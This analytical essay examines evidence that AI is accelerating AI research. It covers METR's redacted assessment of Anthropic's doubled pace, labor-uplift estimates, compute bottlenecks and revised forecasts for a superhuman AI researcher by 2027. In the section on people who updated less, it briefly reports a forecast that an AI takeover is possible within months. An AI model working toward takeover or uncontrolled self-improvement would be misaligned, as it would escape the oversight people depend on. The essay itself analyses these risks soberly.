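
### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so an AI that found a faster way to do it might speed up the training of later AIs. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This exponent describes how fast the work grows as matrices get larger (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The proof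 shows that the best possible methods take about n^2.25.

But the exponent leaves out constant factors. Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 operations. It is faster than the ordinary method only if n^0.75 is larger than C. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^0.75 is 1,000, so the new method would be slower if C were more than 1,000. If C were a trillion, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 10^16 rows, which no computer could store.

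*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that gets as close to the 9/4 exponent as desired. Pass describes its constants as enormous and calls it "galactic", meaning that it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The exponent also counts only arithmetic operations, not the time chips spend moving data. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing, and neither Maier nor Pass reports any saving in AI training.

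AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. But the 1% saving in Gemini's training time came from a better way of splitting ordinary matrix multiplications into smaller pieces.

The proof suggests that the lack of new ideas in the speedruns doesn't reflect a general limit of AI. Prime Intellect was unsure whether its own setup was the cause. But a proof is much easier to check than a new training method.

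### What a 1% saving is worth

Anson Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, while older estimates put it at threefold. At a steady rate, the progress that a one-time saving is worth is

days of progress = 365 × ln[1/(1 − saving)] / ln(yearly growth)

For a 1% saving, this gives 1.6 days at tenfold growth and 3.3 days at threefold. The table also includes the gains on small models, as if they carried over fully to frontier training:

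| Saving | At tenfold growth a year | At threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (AlphaEvolve, Gemini) | 1.6 days | 3.3 days |
| 1.5% (Opus 4.8, METR's test) | 2.4 days | 5 days |
| 11% (Karpathy's agent) | 18 days | 39 days |
| 17% (Fable 5, counting steps as cost) | 30 days | 62 days |

The last row shows a large gain for nine days of work, but Fable 5 started well behind the human record and never caught up. A lab that already used the best human methods might have gained nothing from Fable 5's work.

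A 1% saving on a $100 million training run would be $1 million, enough to pay for a hundred of METR's $10,000 agent runs. So labs have good reason to look for such savings even if each one hardly changes the pace of progress.

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, AI would have to find about 230 savings of 1% each per year to double the pace of software progress. If it grows threefold, AI would have to find about 110. These would have to be savings that people wouldn't have found anyway and that still work when combined. Making software progress 10% faster would take about a tenth as many, or one every two to five weeks.

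Doubling software efficiency takes about 69 successive savings of 1%. The loop speeds itself up only if r is above 1, which means fully automated researchers would have to find each batch of 69 faster than the one before.

A single 1% saving does little to raise the rate of discovery, since it lets a lab run only about 1% more AI researchers or experiments. Better models could raise that rate much more. After 24 hours in Prime Intellect's August test, GPT-5.5's best run had removed 56 steps from the starting recipe and Fable 5's had removed 280. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the fivefold ratio is very rough. The improvements were also mostly familiar, and a lab at the frontier would need models to find new ones.

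## What did the outside assessment of Anthropic find?

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the assessment.

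### Eleven weeks of access

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the review from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

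METR also saw measurements from separate stages of training and forecasts for a future model, it says in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own numbers.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

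| What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|
| The trend in benchmark scores, including some unreleased models | Key intermediate measures of progress |
| The conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| The guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | The reasons for that guess |
| The finding that no obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

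Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from seeing which methods had worked. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

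METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the project. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

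### How the index works

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. An index gets around this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

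where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. If enough models share some benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, credits with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

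If a is 0.2, a model five points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one twenty points above scores 98%, and one thirty points above scores 99.8%. The last two are ten points apart in capability, but their scores are nearly the same. METR warns that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks have this problem. This makes the capability of the newest models the hardest to estimate, and those models matter a lot for deciding whether progress has sped up.

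Under this formula, "twice as fast" means that the logarithm of the odds of success on a given benchmark is now growing at twice its old rate, because each extra point multiplies those odds by the same factor (about 1.22 in this example). That is a reasonable definition of faster progress, but it doesn't mean twice as many discoveries or twice as much useful work.

### Where does the line bend?

AECI scores rose by roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year after. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

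The ratio depends on where the bend is placed. In April, Anthropic fitted the same kind of trend to its models up to Claude Mythos Preview. Placing the bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave a speedup of 1.86 times. Placing it at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, gave 4.28 times, because there was little data after that point besides one very high score.

METR had another half year of data, which helps a great deal. Still, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The baseline also covers only nineteen months, and METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

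There may not have been a bend. To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven kinds of trend. One is a straight line that may bend once if the data justify it, and another fits a separate line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several others curve smoothly, with no specific date of change. We would expect a smooth curve if AI's help with research grew gradually. In that case, 1.9 would be an average over the year, with a lower figure at the start and a higher one by the end.

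### One big jump, or faster progress?

Mythos Preview was the obvious candidate for a one-off jump. It was much better than its predecessors, but Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, returned to the old trend. Mowshowitz was always skeptical of this explanation, but he accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued for it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had several unreleased models, including one it calls Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release. The recent internal models continued to improve at the faster rate. Mowshowitz says that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

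The internal models add less independent evidence than their number suggests. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and noted in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Each pair is probably two versions of the same underlying model. dprkay agrees that the data rule out a jump with no change in slope. But the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

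If part of the past year's gain came from a single jump, the next year's gain should be smaller than a simple extrapolation of METR's line, unless there is another jump.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

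Tuning models to do better on tests than in real use affects the estimate only if the amount of tuning changes over time. A company that always tuned its models to the same degree would have a line that was too high, but with the same slope. If Anthropic had started tuning more in late 2025, its line would have bent upward without its models improving any faster. The change also appears in the public index, so Anthropic's private benchmarks cannot fully explain it.

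That observation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, which also offers a third explanation. Anthropic may have gotten the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Progress at the frontier of AI sped up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and almost all of the speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it also sped up about twofold. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

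I think this is the most serious objection to reading the AECI trend as a sign of AI improving AI, because OpenAI doubled its pace, and stayed at the new pace, without much help from AI. METR was in a good position to test the objection because it had Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used at each stage of training. But readers cannot see those figures, and they cannot use the public AECI scores to distinguish the two explanations.

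### How much is due to AI?

METR's estimate of "perhaps about 80%" applies only to the current acceleration. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues add this to the original pace to estimate a 1.7 times speedup from AI alone, which was far above their August forecasts.

METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The timing strongly suggests this, since Dario Amodei still estimated the total speedup from coding models at only 15–20% in February 2026. Anthropic also interviewed the people responsible for Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI.

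If the pace has been roughly steady since October 2025, the argument requires that the other causes faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since a new training method may bring its largest gains early, but it would be something of a coincidence. The evidence that persuaded METR is redacted.

METR confidently rules out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute, but growth in experiment compute remains possible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. The argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute.

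Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do, and Anthropic also doubles their computing power. Software progress then becomes twice as fast. AI alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, so AI directly accounts for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli also gets a share below 50% for Anthropic, and says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen without more chips. If the question is what caused the acceleration, it seems fair to credit AI with the rest as well, provided Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful.

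Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the speedup came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, AI's share of the speedup is also smaller than the total acceleration suggests.

According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" in interviews. Any speedup from AI so far has come mostly from AI working with people.

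### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capability must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

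In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached a doubling, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, which left it with less evidence for that rating.

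METR read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

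METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, but it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. These judgments are separate because a lab can be making progress at twice its old pace with models that are not yet dangerous. The threshold is useful only if it gives warning before models become dangerous.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, so the wording may be partly defensive. It is still stronger than Anthropic's public statement in August.

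Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends on how the two conditions are read. If the overall pace has to double and AI has to be the main plausible cause, METR's central estimates come very close to meeting them. If AI has to double the pace by itself, the estimated speedup from AI of 1.7 times is too small. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would make that speedup smaller still. Using a baseline from all developers would reduce the overall acceleration to 1.4 times, which would fail the first condition.

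The threshold also concerns overall capability, while AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a benchmark can score. METR is unsure how closely these scores track broader real-world ability. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI is improving much more slowly at open-ended work could accept that AECI is rising twice as fast and still doubt that the overall pace of progress has doubled. The true acceleration could also be higher than METR's estimate, and METR lists closer automation among the possible reasons.

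## What do the measured speedups imply for the disputed parameters?

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it has probably made Anthropic's researchers several times faster, perhaps ten times. That is hard to reconcile with the most severe compute bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, since Anthropic's chip supply was growing throughout.

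### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies a labor uplift of √8, or about 2.83, under Kwa's square-root formula. The full derivation, from July 2026, shows why the answer hardly depends on the formula chosen.

The formula has to assume something about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other research work, such as planning experiments. (This is a different elasticity from σ, which concerns labor and compute.) Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that they now divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and e the elasticity between code and other work. Then

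labor uplift = [½ × u^(e−1) + ½]^(1/(e−1))

increase in code = u^e × (labor uplift)^(1−e)

Setting the increase in code to 8 gives:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The last column barely changes because the speedup per hour of coding and the time spent coding offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to other work. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to have made coding far faster, which also frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day on it, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same eightfold rise.

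Strong complementarity doesn't fit the data. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who could code instantly could double their other work and would need only twice as much code. An elasticity of 0.3 is mathematically possible, but it would mean Anthropic's researchers spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. Kwa thinks the elasticity is probably above 0.5.

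By Greenblatt's rule, a labor uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast if compute is unchanged.

Wordier code weakens this result. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines (the middle of Kwa's rough range) for the same job, real code output has risen 4.4-fold, labor uplift is 2.1, and research speed is 1.5.

Low-value code is a harder problem. The derivation already allows for some of it by assuming that each extra line is worth less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless, because people still choose to spend time writing it. If AI makes it 25 times faster to write, code that would have taken an hour by hand must be worth at least a 25th of an hour of important coding.

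But this argument, like the whole derivation, assumes that people choose sensibly. Merged code is easy to count and writing it with AI can be fun, so people may write more than research needs. Anthropic also has good commercial reasons to write product code that doesn't help research. In both cases, the eightfold rise would overstate the research uplift, whatever the elasticity. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

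### From a doubled pace back to labor uplift

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubled pace to how much faster the researchers must be.

Training compute did not grow faster than before, so software has to account for the whole increase. To double the overall rate of progress, software has to improve three times as fast if it supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

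Cotra then uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so a software speedup of 2 to 3 times requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and extra chips made up for this at the old pace of progress. When progress is faster, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce grows about as fast as before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift has to be about 10 after several months.

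Anthropic's staff reported a very similar figure, about 12×, in October. It comes from informal Slack polls that they answered with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration and software supplied half of earlier progress, these values imply labor uplifts of about 2.2x and 18x, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

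Cotra's formula has σ equal to 1. If labor and compute are complements, researchers have to be faster still. With equal weights and no extra compute, the required labor uplift is:

| Speed of software progress | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2× | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | unlimited |
| 3× | 9 | 12 | 22 | impossible |

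At a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of labor could only double the speed of software progress.

### Why the two answers differ

Kwa's 2.8 and Cotra's 10 cover different periods. The code figure is from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's estimate is for the autumn, when Anthropic's staff had better models. Kwa's figure also leaves out any help with work other than coding.

That help would have to be very large to close the gap. In Kwa's square-root formula, if coding is 8 times as fast, all other work has to be 12.5 times as fast to reach a labor uplift of 10. The other work includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, where AI still relies heavily on people. Coding may have sped up further since the spring, but a tenfold uplift from coding alone would take a hundredfold rise in useful code.

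Extra experiment compute could explain the gap instead. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if Anthropic's experiment compute grew to twice its usual level, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents and attributes about two thirds of earlier progress to software. On the same assumptions, explaining METR's estimate of 1.9 requires a labor uplift of 4.7 without the extra compute and 2.7 with it, which is almost exactly Kwa's figure.

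Anthropic certainly had a reason to give its more productive researchers more chips. It is less clear whether it had chips to spare, because they would have had to come from training runs, products or new data centers.

### The new forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of that speedup below 4%. A speedup that large puts Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

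In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. He and his coauthors now all think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used six methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
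| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI's research taste is high enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
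| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7× speedup | Median February 2027 |

The first method has two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The fourth has two because it is unclear how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff reports are accurate, AI was already helping somewhat, and the forecast is December 2027. If it gave no meaningful help then, its contribution has grown faster and the forecast is July.

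All but the last two of these methods extend a trend without accounting for any further speedup from automation. That could make their dates too late, while relying on staff's reports could make them too early. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears from the table, because nearly all of the data come from one company.

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different parameter values and discarded every run that didn't reach a 1.7× speedup by November 2026. The remaining runs include the effect of further automation, and AI usually has better research taste in them than in the simple extrapolation. In a second version, they kept only runs that had also reached 1.2× in May, and the forecast moved later. AI's contribution would then have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 of the old pace in six months, which is fast, but it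 had grown even faster in most of the runs that reached 1.7×.

Filtering treats 1.7 as if it were known. Someone who gave a value that high less than a 4% chance, and then saw an estimate as uncertain as METR's, should normally end up between their old expectation and the new number. The filtered runs also come from a part of the model's range that its authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The authors' overall forecast is more cautious than the February median.

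The AI Futures Project looked for its mistake in both the parameters and the structure of its model, but reached no firm conclusion. One of its top candidates is how the model treats coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. This is plausible because the project lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before full automation when it replaced its model in December 2025. If METR is right, it may have lowered that estimate too much.

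### What if the acceleration compounds?

Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that AI improving its own software is enough to keep progress accelerating, so the prediction is not evidence for or against that assumption. Cotra's naive extrapolation also reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic's index now rises by 29 points a year. If every further 29 points doubled the pace, the index would reach infinity in about 17 months. If the pace stayed the same, the index would rise by about 42 points in those 17 months, which would have taken nearly three years at the old rate.

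We can't tell from METR's data which of these to expect. The pace doubles once in the fitted line, in October 2025, and is constant after that. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that a twofold speedup could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. This is possible, but whether it happens depends on the same disputed parameters. Linch adds that even a one-time doubling could bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

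### The people who updated less

Many forecasters have revised their predictions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's measurement but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, because small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. He also thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

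Tadepalli disputes more of the argument, after first writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Besides the attribution to AI, Tadepalli doubts that labor uplift is anywhere near the 7 to 12 times that some calculations use. If AI made researchers 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing frontier AI. (The first number is so high because extra people help less than extra speed. Tadepalli's figures treat a sevenfold uplift as worth about 49 times as many people.)

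Probably few researchers would agree to that trade. OpenAI's researchers were willing to give up only 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a labor uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12.

This is a good reason to distrust the 12×, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, the total uplift would be about 2×. OpenAI's researchers also work at a different company and use different models. Still, Tadepalli seems right to suspect that the wording matters. People who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

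Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which has caught up on public benchmarks even though its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided who was ahead, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google may have made up for weaker AI with other advantages and, as Tadepalli concedes, may still be behind on unreleased models.

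The objection to the extrapolation may matter most for forecasts of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project assumes that getting from an SAR to AI that beats experts at nearly everything is a matter of more AI research. People with long timelines often think that step needs data from outside AI research, which an SAR couldn't produce just by thinking. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds, as Tadepalli says. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can keep their view too, since the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers.

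### Compute bottlenecks

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: how much research labor each gain in capability adds (h), how much extra research that labor produces (c), and how much the research improves AI (r). These are the three factors in the condition r × c × h > 1.

For the second link, a σ of 0.5 or lower now looks unlikely. With equal weights, a σ of 0.5 is impossible if AI made software progress more than twice as fast without extra experiment compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, the maximum speedup at a σ of 0.67 is 2.25 times, so that value looks doubtful too.

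A low σ could still be consistent with METR's results for either of two reasons. The acceleration could be smaller, since at METR's low end software progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, which a σ of 0.5 allows. Or experiment compute could have increased. Doubling it doubles the ceiling, so labor and compute could be strong complements and still produce everything METR observed.

Davidson's wording became more cautious. In the first version of the post, on November 12, Davidson wrote that the doubling "rules out strong 'bottleneck' views" held by some economists. Six days later, Davidson wrote only that the doubling counted against the most extreme of these views.

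The measured speedups can't distinguish between the values of σ that most people argue about. Making software progress 2.4 times as fast takes a labor uplift of about 6 if σ is 1, 7 if it is 0.83 and 9 if it is 0.71, and nobody can measure uplift precisely enough to tell these apart. But these values lead to very different futures. If σ is 1, another 1% of labor now speeds up research by 0.5%. If it is 0.71, the value closest to the manufacturing estimate, the gain is only 0.29%, and research can never become more than about six times as fast without extra chips. Davidson still considers limits of this kind very plausible.

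### Returns to research

A low r is hard to reconcile with the view that AI caused the acceleration. Suppose software progress is now twice as fast, experiment compute is on trend, and the faster pace has already produced one extra doubling of efficiency. The next ideas are harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes more than the original labor uplift of 4. With equal weights for labor and compute, and no loss from duplicated work, the requirement becomes 4 × 2^(2/r):

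| r, counting labor and compute together | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64× |
| 1 | 16× |
| 2 | 8× |
| 4 | 5.7× |

One extra doubling is a modest assumption, because if software efficiency used to grow threefold a year, a full year at double the pace would bring 1.6 extra doublings. At an r of 0.5, researchers would therefore need an uplift far above even what Anthropic's staff report.

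Skeptics can avoid this conclusion by attributing more of the acceleration to experiment compute. Attributing it to a productive new method, such as reinforcement learning, helps them less. As Davidson points out, the same effort would then have produced more progress than expected, which is also a reason to raise r, at least for now.

An r above 1 can still be too low for a software intelligence explosion, which requires an r above 2 if the weights are equal. The estimates based on OpenAI's spending were 0.96 and 2.0. METR's findings fit the higher estimate better, but they don't show that r is above 2. Some of Anthropic's software progress may also have depended on larger training runs, and that part would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

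### Labor and taste

Davidson changed his mind most about the first link. Over about two years' worth of progress on the index, research labor seems to have grown much more than he expected.

The growth in labor uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index may still be below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration needs. Anthropic's staff reported a labor uplift of about 4 in March and 12 in October. Anthropic's own index rose by about 17 points over the same period, so if the two indexes have points of similar size, uplift grew by about 7% per point. Greenblatt's guess for April was only 1.55. Growth from there to Cotra's figure of 10 for October would be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold. If Cotra's figure is right, someone who thinks staff exaggerated in the spring has more reason to expect a self-sustaining acceleration, because a lower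 starting point implies faster growth.

The measured speedups are even weaker evidence about research taste. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI now has the taste of a median researcher by fitting its model to METR's figure, so the estimate isn't independent evidence. Faster coding, better-chosen experiments or extra chips could each have produced the same trend in the index.

Linch reads the speedup as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business, with well-defined problems that AI can solve without broad judgment. A labor uplift near 10 would support this, because faster coding alone can hardly explain an uplift that large. An uplift of 2 or 3 could occur with AI doing most of the coding and people still supplying nearly all of the research taste.
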